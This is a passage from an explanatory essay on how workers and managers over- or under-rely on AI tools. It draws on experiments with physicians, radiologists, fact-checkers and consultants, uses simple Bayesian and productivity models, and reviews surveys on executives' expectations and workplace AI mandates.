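| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
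| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer about two times in three. Relying on citations was still reasonable, because they were good evidence. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in a citation, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Physicians who relied on citations gained far more often than they lost. A rule like "be more sceptical of the AI" would have prevented some of the 15 bad switches in the table's first column, but it could also have prevented some of the 93 good ones.

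This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring a belief, because the physicians recorded what they thought of the evidence before they decided, but they didn't say how often they expected CORA to be right. The experiment didn't randomize which citations looked convincing, so a physician who was already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in them and to switch. The 48 cases in which only the physician was right are also a small sample.

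The physicians had an advantage because they committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, whereas most software shows the AI's answer first. A Columbia University researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. Explanations don't reliably help. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of several medical trials, cites one in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations. It also cites a 2026 trial in which doctors with AI outperformed doctors with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. Most of the recent evidence in medicine describes tools that help on average but mislead in a minority of cases.

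### Less accurate and more confident

In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and measured how sure they were of their answers. People could decline to answer any question. Some had access to an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had picked questions that it nearly always got wrong.

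With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. The AI's errors must have replaced some answers people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In the first experiment, people with AI also rarely admitted ignorance, declining to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without AI.

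The second experiment asked people how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI, money at stake | 73.5 | 17% |

If the confidence scale is read as a percentage, people's confidence in their own answers roughly matched their accuracy when they worked without AI. With AI, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 66 points. An employee who is this overconfident has little reason to check her work, because she feels sure of it even when it is mostly wrong.

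Some of this was lack of effort, since people relied on the AI less when they earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it, payment raised their accuracy from 7% to 14%. People without AI stayed at 27%, so payment closed about a third of the gap. Larger payments might close more. But in work by Shaw and Nave that the researchers summarise, people who consulted an AI that was secretly made to err became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

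Qi and Wang cite the film experiments as evidence that people overestimate AI, but the experiments measured confidence in the final answer, not beliefs about how often the AI succeeds. Someone who correctly thinks that chatbots get most film questions right would still have gone wrong on six questions chosen to make a chatbot fail. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

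Newer models also do better on these questions. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered them correctly, though all three failed the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't apply to current tools, but the rise in confidence may. It seems to come from having a fluent answer, and newer tools provide those just as readily.

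### Better tools and less checking

People tend to watch a tool less closely as it gets better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found this in a 2022 experiment with recruiters. In their later work with the consultants, he and his colleagues call the effect "falling asleep at the wheel". Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the same worry about current chatbots, whose remaining errors are harder to spot because they sound convincing.

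A tool that fails less often is worth checking less, so a drop in attention is a mistake only if it is larger than the improvement justifies. A better tool can then lower output, as it does in Qi and Wang's model, where a project succeeds with probability:

success = 1 − e^(−a − t)

In this model, *a* is the strength of the AI, *t* is the time the worker spends reviewing and correcting its output, and *e* is about 2.718. With no review, the AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−a). Each project takes a fixed setup time plus *t*, so a worker who reviews for longer completes fewer projects. She picks the *t* that she thinks will give her the largest number of successful projects.

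Suppose she works eight hours a day, each project takes 30 minutes to set up, and t is in units of ten minutes, so a ten-minute review fixes 63% of the AI's failures. She believes the AI's strength, a, is twice its true value. The first two rows of the table show what happens when her employer replaces a weak tool with a better one, and the third shows the better tool when she judges its strength correctly.

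| Believed AI success | True AI success | Review per project | Projects per day | Share that succeed | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 9 minutes | 12.3 | 71% | 8.8 |
| 75% | 50% | None | 16.0 | 50% | 8.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 9 minutes | 12.3 | 80% | 9.8 |

With the better tool, her output falls from 8.8 successful projects a day to 8.0 because she stops reviewing altogether. With a correct belief, she would have reached 9.8. She also starts 16 projects a day instead of 12, so she looks busier, but her failures rise from between three and four a day to eight.

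Once the tool succeeds more than about 55% of the time, she again completes more good projects than she did with the weak tool, even if she reviews nothing. The example counts a failed project as worth nothing, but an undetected failure often does harm. Including that harm would make the better tool look worse and prolong the period in which it lowers output. The recruiters' experiment suggests that attention falls as tools improve, but the size of any loss in this model depends entirely on the numbers assumed.

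### When someone else has to find the error

Workers usually pass unchecked work on to someone else. In the consultants' experiment, graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for how clear, persuasive and coherent it was. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 out of 10 when written without AI and about 6.7 to 7.1 when written with GPT-4. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged 6.0. A manager who went by the quality of the argument would often have preferred the wrong advice.

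In September 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, and researchers at Stanford published a survey about "workslop", their name for AI-made work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to work out what is missing or wrong. Suppose an employee saves 40 minutes by sending a report without checking it, and five colleagues each spend 15 minutes making sense of it. The colleagues lose 75 minutes in total, so the firm is 35 minutes worse off. The employee notices only the 40 minutes she saved, so she still believes that AI makes her faster.

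The survey's estimate of the time lost per incident comes from the recipients' own accounts, so it deserves the same caution as workers' estimates of the time AI saves them. Recipients remember the worst cases best, and they have to guess whether a colleague used AI. Some of the time would have been lost anyway, because people wrote bad reports long before chatbots existed. A company that sells coaching to employers also benefits if employers think their staff use AI badly. The estimate could still be right, but a reliable figure would require timing how long recipients spend on work made with and without AI. Even then, we wouldn't know why the sender didn't check the work. She may have overrated the tool, or known that the report was poor and left the problem to her colleagues.

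The errors sometimes affect people outside the firm. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, a lawyer submitted citations that an AI had made up, and the court imposed a sanction. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention six fictitious cases in filings by New York lawyers. Qi and Wang treat *Mata* as an example of someone who worked less carefully because he overestimated the AI's abilities.

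Only an extreme belief about the AI's accuracy would make it reasonable for a lawyer not to check its citations. Suppose looking them up takes half an hour, and being caught with a false one does as much harm as losing 100 hours of work. Skipping the check then makes sense only if the lawyer thinks the chance of a false citation is below 1 in 200. A lawyer with a merely generous opinion of the AI would still have checked, unless he was badly short of time or had never considered that it might invent a case. The second possibility is also a wrong belief, but it concerns the kind of mistake an AI can make rather than how often it makes one.

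Deloitte Australia partially refunded a client in October 2025 over a report that contained unchecked AI output. Refunds and court sanctions shift some of the loss onto the people who skipped the check and give them a reason to check next time. A colleague who spends an afternoon repairing someone else's report usually has no similar way to shift the loss onto its author.

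## When workers ignore or override a tool that does better

A manager who summarises a supply contract by hand, when a chatbot could do it just as well, loses most of an hour but leaves no error for anyone to find. Noticing the loss requires knowing how well the tool would have done the same task, and few offices run a tool on work their staff do by hand. Researchers who make this comparison often find that people given AI advice do worse than if they had accepted it. Some of these people underestimate the tool, and others overestimate their own ability.

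### Why people who know they are weak gain most

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people online to judge age from faces, as bar staff do. Participants looked at 160 photographs and gave the probability that each person was over 21. Half of the people photographed were over 21 but no older than 26, and the rest were 16 to 19, so many faces were hard to judge. For half of the photographs, 493 randomly chosen participants also saw an AI's estimate. The researchers told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. It would have ranked in the top 6% of people working alone.

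The photographs without AI advice gave two measures of each person. Ability was the share of photographs on which the person's estimate fell on the right side of 50%. Confidence was the probability they gave to the answer they leaned towards, so estimates of 80% and 20% both count as 80% confidence. Calibration depends on the difference between the two:

net confidence = average confidence − share of correct answers

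Someone who is 75% confident on average but right 60% of the time has a net confidence of 15 percentage points. The closer this figure is to zero, the better calibrated the person is. About four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who had it did worse than they would have by copying its answer every time. Less able people gained more, and among people of equal ability, the better calibrated gained more. Someone with low ability and good calibration (each one standard deviation from the average) gained nearly 10 points, compared with about 3 for someone with high ability and poor calibration.

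Suppose two people are each right 60% of the time and work with an AI that is right 75% of the time. One knows her own accuracy and accepts the AI's answer whenever they disagree, so her accuracy rises to 75%. The other thinks he is right 85% of the time, so he keeps his own answers and stays at 60%. Underconfidence can also lower accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time but thinks it is 70% would follow the AI and fall to 75%. Caplin and colleagues found signs of both mistakes. More confident people did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people did relatively worse on photographs where it was wrong.

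They then estimated how much AI would narrow the differences between people if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They measured these differences by the gap in predicted accuracy between someone a quarter of the way from the top and someone a quarter of the way from the bottom:

| | Gap in accuracy (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.8 | |
| With AI, people as they are | 3.9 | 34% |
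| With AI, everyone perfectly calibrated | 2.3 | 61% |

Perfect calibration would therefore nearly double the AI's effect on inequality, because the least able participants, who had the most to gain from the AI, were also among the worst calibrated. Without AI, perfect calibration would hardly change the gap, because knowing that you are bad at guessing ages helps only when you have someone or something better to defer to.

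The last row of the table is a calculation, because the researchers didn't make anyone better calibrated. It assumes that people who became well calibrated would gain as much as people who already are. Well-calibrated people may differ in other ways that help them use advice, although adjusting for scores on a reasoning test barely changed the result.

### Two routes to the same wrong answer

Someone who overrides a good AI may overrate their own information or underrate the AI's, and the answer they give doesn't show which. Economists separate the two by comparing people with an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary person who gives each piece of evidence exactly the weight it deserves. The comparison is easiest in odds. A probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1, or 3, and someone who combines two pieces of evidence ends up with:

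final odds = (own odds)^c × (AI's odds)^b

If the two pieces of evidence are independent, and "true" and "false" were equally likely to begin with, an ideal Bayesian gives a weight of 1 to both the AI (b) and their own information (c). A c above 1 means people are overconfident in their own information. A b below 1 means they give the AI too little weight, which economists call AI neglect.

Suppose a fact-checker's own reading suggests a 30% chance that a statement is true (odds of 3/7), while the AI puts the chance at 75% (odds of 3). The ideal Bayesian multiplies the two odds to get 9/7, or a 56% chance, and answers "true". The other two rows in the table below use weights that researchers estimated, one set from amateur fact-checkers and the other from radiologists.

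| | Weight on own information (c) | Weight on the AI (b) | Final probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 56% | True |
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 38% | False |
| Radiologists | 0.88 | 0.26 | 39% | False |

The fact-checkers and the radiologists would reach almost the same wrong answer, but they would need different corrections. Giving the AI its full weight would bring the fact-checkers to only 44%, so they would still answer "false". They would reach 51% and answer "true" if they instead stopped exaggerating their own information.

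### Fact-checkers who overrated themselves

The fact-checkers' weights come from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). In July 2024, the researchers had 1,501 online participants each judge whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

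People were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and much worse on others. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it put the chance at 95%.

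Participants were far too sure of their own judgments. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. To find out how much this mattered, Agarwal and colleagues ran a second stage in which people judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. The judgments made without AI showed how well people's own information predicted whether a statement was true. The researchers could then calculate what an ideal Bayesian would have concluded by combining that information with the AI's probability.

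By this estimate, correcting the overconfidence alone would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting the AI neglect alone by 0.1. An ideal Bayesian would gain 2.2 points. The researchers hadn't planned this calculation before the experiment, and it assumes that everyone combines information the same way, but the difference between 1.7 and 0.1 is large. These people had a fairly accurate view of the AI but still relied on it too little.

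They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave an answer with high confidence than when it was undecided. This drop in effort had little effect on the quality of their own information, and they would have scored higher on the high-confidence statements by following the AI. An employer who saw only the time sheets might have mistaken the drop for too much reliance on the AI.

This habit does more harm as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly when it could search the web. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right 83.0% of the time, which is 3.4 points worse than if they copied the AI. People using GPT-4o did slightly better than they would have by copying it. The result for Sol is a prediction, and people might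 defer more to a model they knew to be better. Sol's true accuracy is probably also higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, sometimes with the predictions of a 2019 image classifier and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists. On this measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

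Yet the AI didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though they used it. When they could see the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a patient didn't have a condition, but less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

AI neglect can't explain this pattern on its own, because someone who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray and they had already taken much of that information into account.

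Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also predicts 30%, based on the same shadow. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so the AI's prediction looks like additional evidence. If she gave it full weight as separate evidence, she would raise her estimate to 62%. Even if she underweights the prediction, giving it a weight of only 0.26, she ends up at 38%, which is still too high.

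The real radiologists did much the same. When the AI put the chance of a condition between 20% and 60%, seeing its prediction raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal Bayesian would have lowered them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical model around this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their model, the overlap between what the person and the AI know helps determine whether the AI improves or worsens decisions.

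A hospital that ran its own trial of this AI might see no change in average accuracy and conclude that the tool was useless. The same data show that someone who correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Without that calculation, the hospital would not know that it was missing a possible gain in accuracy.

The fact-checkers overrated themselves, while the radiologists underrated the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This would also fit Logg and colleagues' finding that national security professionals took less advice from an algorithm than lay people did. But the two experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the fact-checkers learned the right answer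 after every statement, which may have corrected their opinion of the AI.

It is also unclear whether the radiologists had a low opinion of the AI. In a survey afterwards, only 16% said it was inaccurate and 13% said it was unlikely to help in practice. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists misunderstood how the AI worked or made mistakes in combining its predictions with their own. If they made mistakes in combining the predictions, telling radiologists how accurate the AI is might change very little.

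Their beliefs about themselves seem to have mattered too. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) applied Caplin and colleagues' method to 68 of these radiologists and again found that the less able and the better calibrated gained more from AI. The evidence for calibration may be stronger, because an earlier analysis of the same experiment found that radiologists' accuracy without AI didn't reliably predict how much AI helped them.

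### Doctors who scored below the model alone

A chatbot gives doctors reasons as well as a probability, which might make good advice easier to recognise. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The interval around the difference runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so GPT-4 may have helped a little. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

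The trial didn't test why doctors failed to match the model, so it doesn't prove that they ignored good advice, as many people believe. Goh and colleagues suggest that some doctors stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, which would be under-reliance. They also suggest that doctors wrote poor prompts. A doctor whose prompt drew a weak answer from GPT-4 could have accepted all of it and still scored well below 92%. The scoring may also have favoured the model. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes it, doctors earned points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and someone with an hour for up to six cases may leave out evidence that seems obvious.

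Later results have been better for doctors with AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five cases with no clear right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional resources. The model was again GPT-4, so a better model doesn't explain the improvement, but the type of decision might. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial that changed the tool instead, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with doctors on a diagnosis. Doctors with AI also did better in the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* cites. Goh and colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to how doctors do with AI today, though it still shows how far a team can fall short of its stronger member.

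### When an override is justified

Overriding a tool can be the right decision when a person knows something that the tool doesn't. In the radiology experiment, for example, the AI had only the X-rays, and radiologists became more accurate when they could also read the patient's history. An override is a mistake only if the extra information is less useful than the person thinks.

Managers who hire staff can easily believe that they have information that a hiring test lacks, because they have met the candidates. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that when managers overrode a hiring test's recommendations, the people they hired left sooner. If interviews had made these managers better than the test at predicting who would stay, those hires should have stayed longer.

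Caplin and colleagues cite this study when they argue that overconfident people override accurate predictions, but a manager might instead override a prediction because she likes a candidate or cares more about skill than about how long the person stays. A manager who does overrate her judgment will have trouble finding out, because she never learns how long the candidate she turned down would have stayed.

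### Thinking well of an AI and still not using it

One recent experiment seems to point in the other direction. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) report that people suffer from "AI optimism". They showed 240 people the age, education, occupation and working hours of twelve Americans. For each American, participants chose either to judge for themselves whether the person earned more than $50,000 or to delegate the question to an AI. The AI, a simple statistical program, was right 77% of the time. Participants didn't see its answers and got no feedback.

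Participants rated their own ability and the AI's in general before they started, and then again for each case. In the group that received no extra information, the average rating of the AI rose from 64.9% in general to 74.7% for particular cases. Spitzer and Holstein call this rise AI optimism. It was statistically significant in every group except the one whose only extra information was the AI's accuracy for different kinds of people.

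The conflict with the other experiments is smaller than it sounds. "Optimism" here means only that people rated the AI more highly than they had a few minutes earlier. Their second rating was still slightly below the AI's measured accuracy of 77%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because participants were rating how well suited the AI was to a case, not the probability that it would be right. The change of scale, from seven points for the general ratings to a 0 to 100% slider for the later ones, could have produced some of the rise. But participants' ratings of themselves, made on the same two scales, hardly changed.

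Thinking highly of the AI also doesn't lead people to delegate if they think just as highly of themselves. In the group without extra information, people's average rating of themselves for particular cases was 74.7%, the same as their rating of the AI. When participants rated themselves higher on a case than they had in general, they were less likely to delegate it, and the results were worse. Like the amateur fact-checkers, they may have judged the AI reasonably but overrated themselves. But Spitzer and Holstein didn't randomly assign these ratings, so something else about the cases could explain the worse results.

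Whether people have seen the AI make a mistake may also matter. These participants never had, whereas people in the algorithm aversion experiments lost confidence in a model after watching it err. Someone who is optimistic about an AI before using it can become too pessimistic after its first bad answer.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy

Workers may also avoid a tool they know is good because their company bans it. In the invented task that takes 60 minutes by hand, delegating without checking takes 20 minutes on average when the tool succeeds 95% of the time. The ban therefore adds an average of 40 minutes to the task, even for an employee whose beliefs about the tool are accurate. The ban may still be sensible, for example if the tool would send confidential documents to another firm, or it may rest on a manager's outdated opinion of what AI can do.

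Fear of looking less competent can have the same effect. Suppose the employee expects her manager to think less of her if she uses AI, and she minds this as much as 45 extra minutes of work. Delegating the task now seems as bad to her as 65 minutes of work, so she does it by hand. Someone who dislikes the tool, or enjoys doing the work herself, makes a similar calculation. The choice may be reasonable for her, but her employer still pays for the extra 40 minutes.

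It is harder to judge whether workers override AI because they fear liability. A doctor might refuse to rule out a disease on an AI's advice because she would be held responsible for a missed case. Agarwal and colleagues considered this explanation for the radiologists, but two results count against it. On average, the radiologists lowered their estimates of disease when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and they became more accurate as a result. If liability were the reason, the AI's predictions should have raised their estimates but never lowered them. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy also made no significant difference. But the radiologists knew that the X-rays came from past patients, so nobody could sue them over a mistake. Liability could affect their decisions more in a hospital.

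Asking workers how often they think the tool succeeds would help separate these cases. Showing an employee the tool's record might change what she does if she puts its success rate at 40% when it is 95%, but it won't if she gives the right figure and still works by hand.

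## How managers misjudge AI and what follows for their firms

A manager's wrong belief about an AI tool can waste employees' time even when they judge the tool correctly. Suppose the tool succeeds 30% of the time in the invented task that takes 60 minutes by hand. The employees know this and work by hand, but their manager thinks it succeeds 80% of the time and orders everyone to use it. Delegating and checking then takes 72 minutes on average. An employee who made this mistake about only her own work would lose 12 minutes each time, but the manager's order makes a firm where 500 people do the task once a day lose 100 hours of work daily.

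### Where managers' beliefs come from

The managers who decide whether to buy an AI tool, or how many people to employ, often don't do the work the tool will change, so they depend on demonstrations, vendors' claims and what their staff tell them. If a tool handles 60 contracts out of 100 well, the vendor will demonstrate it on one of those 60, and the manager will learn almost nothing about the other 40. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) argue that the industry's predictions, such as AI eliminating half the workforce within a decade, have provided the rationale for a boom in capital spending.

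Staff can mislead managers by exaggerating their AI use or by hiding it. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 US workers in which 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders. Visier, which ran the survey, sells workforce analysis software, so it benefits when employers doubt what their staff tell them. TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI* cites a Slack survey in which nearly half of desk workers felt uncomfortable telling managers that they used AI, partly for fear of looking lazy.

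The two kinds of false report don't reliably cancel out. Suppose AI saves time for 40 employees out of 100. If 30 of the other 60 claim that it helps them too, and 15 of the 40 keep quiet, the manager hears of 55 successes. To find the true number, the manager would need to know how many employees made false claims and how many hid their use.

Workers have some reason to hide their use of AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted the employee 68% of the time if she hadn't used AI and 24% of the time if she had. Supervisors who have read many bad AI reports may be right to be wary. But an employee who expects this reaction won't mention that she used AI to write a good report, and her manager will go on thinking that AI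 produces mostly bad ones.

### How leaders and staff differ

According to CIO Dive, an executive at WalkMe said, "The higher you go in a company, the more they believe in AI." WalkMe sells software that helps staff use new tools, so a gap between leaders and staff is good for its business. Better evidence comes from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They also put the same questions to about 3,000 US employees. The average answers about the next three years were:

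| Expected effect of AI on the firm | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Employment | −1.2% | +0.5% |

Executives expected more from AI in the future, but employees were more positive about what it had already done for productivity, so seniority doesn't simply make people more optimistic. The two groups also have different information, since an employee knows whether the tool gets her contracts right while an executive sees the sales figures.

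The executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, close to the employees' 1.8 hours, although 28% of the executives didn't use it at all. Their errors more likely come from using it for different work than from using it too little. A chief executive who gets a good draft of a speech in two minutes has learned little about how well the same tool processes insurance claims.

People who work for AI developers expect even more. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its own staff and 10,980 US adults what they thought AI would be able to do (sample sizes from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026, a Korean summary of the study). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work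 by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

They also differed on how much time AI saves now. Of the US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. These are perceived gains, and both groups could be overestimating them. But Anthropic staff may really save more time, because many of them write software and they have more practice. A manager elsewhere would be wrong to plan around their experience. If she expects a 100-hour project to take 25 hours and her own staff need 50, she will promise a delivery date that is far too early, even though AI has halved the time.

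### Perceived gains and the gains that revenue implies

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives at US firms around the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker, revenue and employment at each firm. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), their earlier summary of the results, gives the average perceived gain in output per worker as 1.8% for 2025. They then calculated a second figure from the same executives' other answers:

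implied gain = revenue growth credited to AI − employment growth credited to AI

If AI raises a firm's revenue by 2% and lets it employ 1% fewer people, revenue per employee rises by about 3%. The average implied gain for 2025 was 0.6%, a third of the perceived gain. The gap appears in both small firms and large ones, which Baslandze and colleagues define as those with at least 500 workers:

| Average change credited to AI, 2025 | Small firms | Large firms |
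|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +1.67% | +2.10% |
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% |
| Employment | −0.01% | −0.01% |

Since employment barely changed, nearly all of the implied gain comes from revenue.

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags behind real improvements. A firm may spend its first year with AI experimenting and training people, and better products may take time to win customers. As evidence, they note that the gains executives perceived for 2025 closely match the implied gains they expect for 2026, which average 1.8%. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people. Executives who were too optimistic about output in 2025 could easily be too optimistic about revenue in 2026, and the two figures would still match. The researchers also warn that optimism can influence survey answers.

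The other reading is that executives overestimate how much more their staff produce. Few of them can time the work, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI even on tasks they had done themselves. The survey can't show which reading is right, because the implied gain also depends on executives' estimates, and it is hard to say how much of a year's sales growth came from AI.

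Both readings could also be wrong. An accountant who finishes the monthly accounts two days early has become more productive, but the firm sells no more unless she uses those days for something customers will pay for. The answer options may also exaggerate the gap. Executives chose from bands such as "1 to 5%", and the researchers counted "little to no change" as zero. If AI had raised revenue by 0.8% at every firm, most executives would probably have chosen "little to no change", and the average would have been near zero.

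### Little effect so far, more expected

Yotzov and colleagues' results look much worse at first. Although 69% of firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, and executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

The two surveys got different results partly because they asked different questions. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee, which is closer to Baslandze and colleagues' implied gain than to their perceived one. An executive could believe that AI had made her staff faster and correctly answer that it hadn't changed sales per employee, so the result doesn't mean that nine in ten executives think AI is useless.

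The expected gain also comes from a minority of executives. Over the next three years, 60% expected no effect, 25% expected a gain of less than 5%, and 12% expected a larger gain. The researchers counted each gain above 5% as 7.5%, so this last group contributes 0.9 points of the 1.4-point average. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends heavily on a fairly small group of enthusiastic firms.

Yotzov and colleagues trust these forecasts partly because the executives had forecast their own firms' sales and employment well in the past. Across about 36,000 sales forecasts, each extra percentage point of predicted growth was associated with about half a point of extra actual growth. The forecasts were informative, but firms that predicted unusually high growth tended to grow less than they expected. Forecasting next year's sales is also easier than forecasting how a new technology will affect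 sales over three years.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares US businesses' predictions of their AI use with their actual use between 2023 and 2026. Businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at close to the rate they predicted. They seem to have learned from their mistakes, but it is much easier for a firm to count the teams that use AI than to work out what those teams gain from it.

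Executives who reported no effect by the end of 2025 but expected one by the end of 2028 were being consistent, because the tools were improving quickly. They may even have underestimated the future effect. Output depends on the targets and staffing levels they set in the meantime for tools that their employees haven't used yet.

### Requiring people to use AI

Many employers now push their staff to use AI. In a survey described in HRTech Cube's *AI Boosts Output Demands, 3 in 10 Workers Report Higher Load*, 60% of workers said managers or leaders expected or required them to use it, including 21% who said it was required. Nearly half said managers mentioned AI when giving them extra work. In WalkMe's survey of 2,000 workers, reported by CIO Dive, more than half said their manager or team now wanted them to get more done per hour because of AI.

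If a manager expects too much of AI, workers may meet the target by checking less. Suppose a team writes 100 reports a week, AI allows it to write 105 of the same quality, and the manager raises the target to 120. The easiest way to produce the other 15 is to stop checking some of the AI's output. The manager then counts 120 reports and concludes he was right about AI. He may not connect the errors customers find months later with the target he set.

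Employers can also reward the use of AI itself. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 software developers in five countries by Adaptavist, a technology company. The survey found that 52% used AI more often than necessary because their employer expected it, and 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work. AI use was becoming a formal measure of performance for 58%.

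Pressure to use AI probably explains why some employees use it for show. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that people feel this pressure even when AI slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. McEachran reports that Andrea Derler, Visier's principal of research, thinks employees are more likely to exaggerate when employers require AI use or seem to judge them on it. A mandate can therefore distort the information managers need to judge whether it works. An employee who loses 12 minutes on every task but reports saving time gives her manager a reason to extend the mandate to other teams.

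The loss depends on how employees comply. In the task with a tool that succeeds 30% of the time, an employee who delegates and checks the result loses 12 minutes compared with working by hand, while one who delegates without checking loses 90 minutes. An employee who only wants to raise her usage figures could ask a chatbot a few trivial questions a day, which would waste very little time. The manager would see the same rise in use in all three cases.

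These surveys don't measure lost output. A developer who says she uses AI "more than necessary" is giving her own view, and she may underrate the tool, in which case the pressure could be saving her time. Managers also have a sensible reason to push for AI, since people can't learn what a tool does well without trying it. That supports giving staff time to try it, but it doesn't justify ranking them by how much they use it. According to TechRadar, a quarter of the workers whose employers expected them to use AI received no instruction in how to do so.

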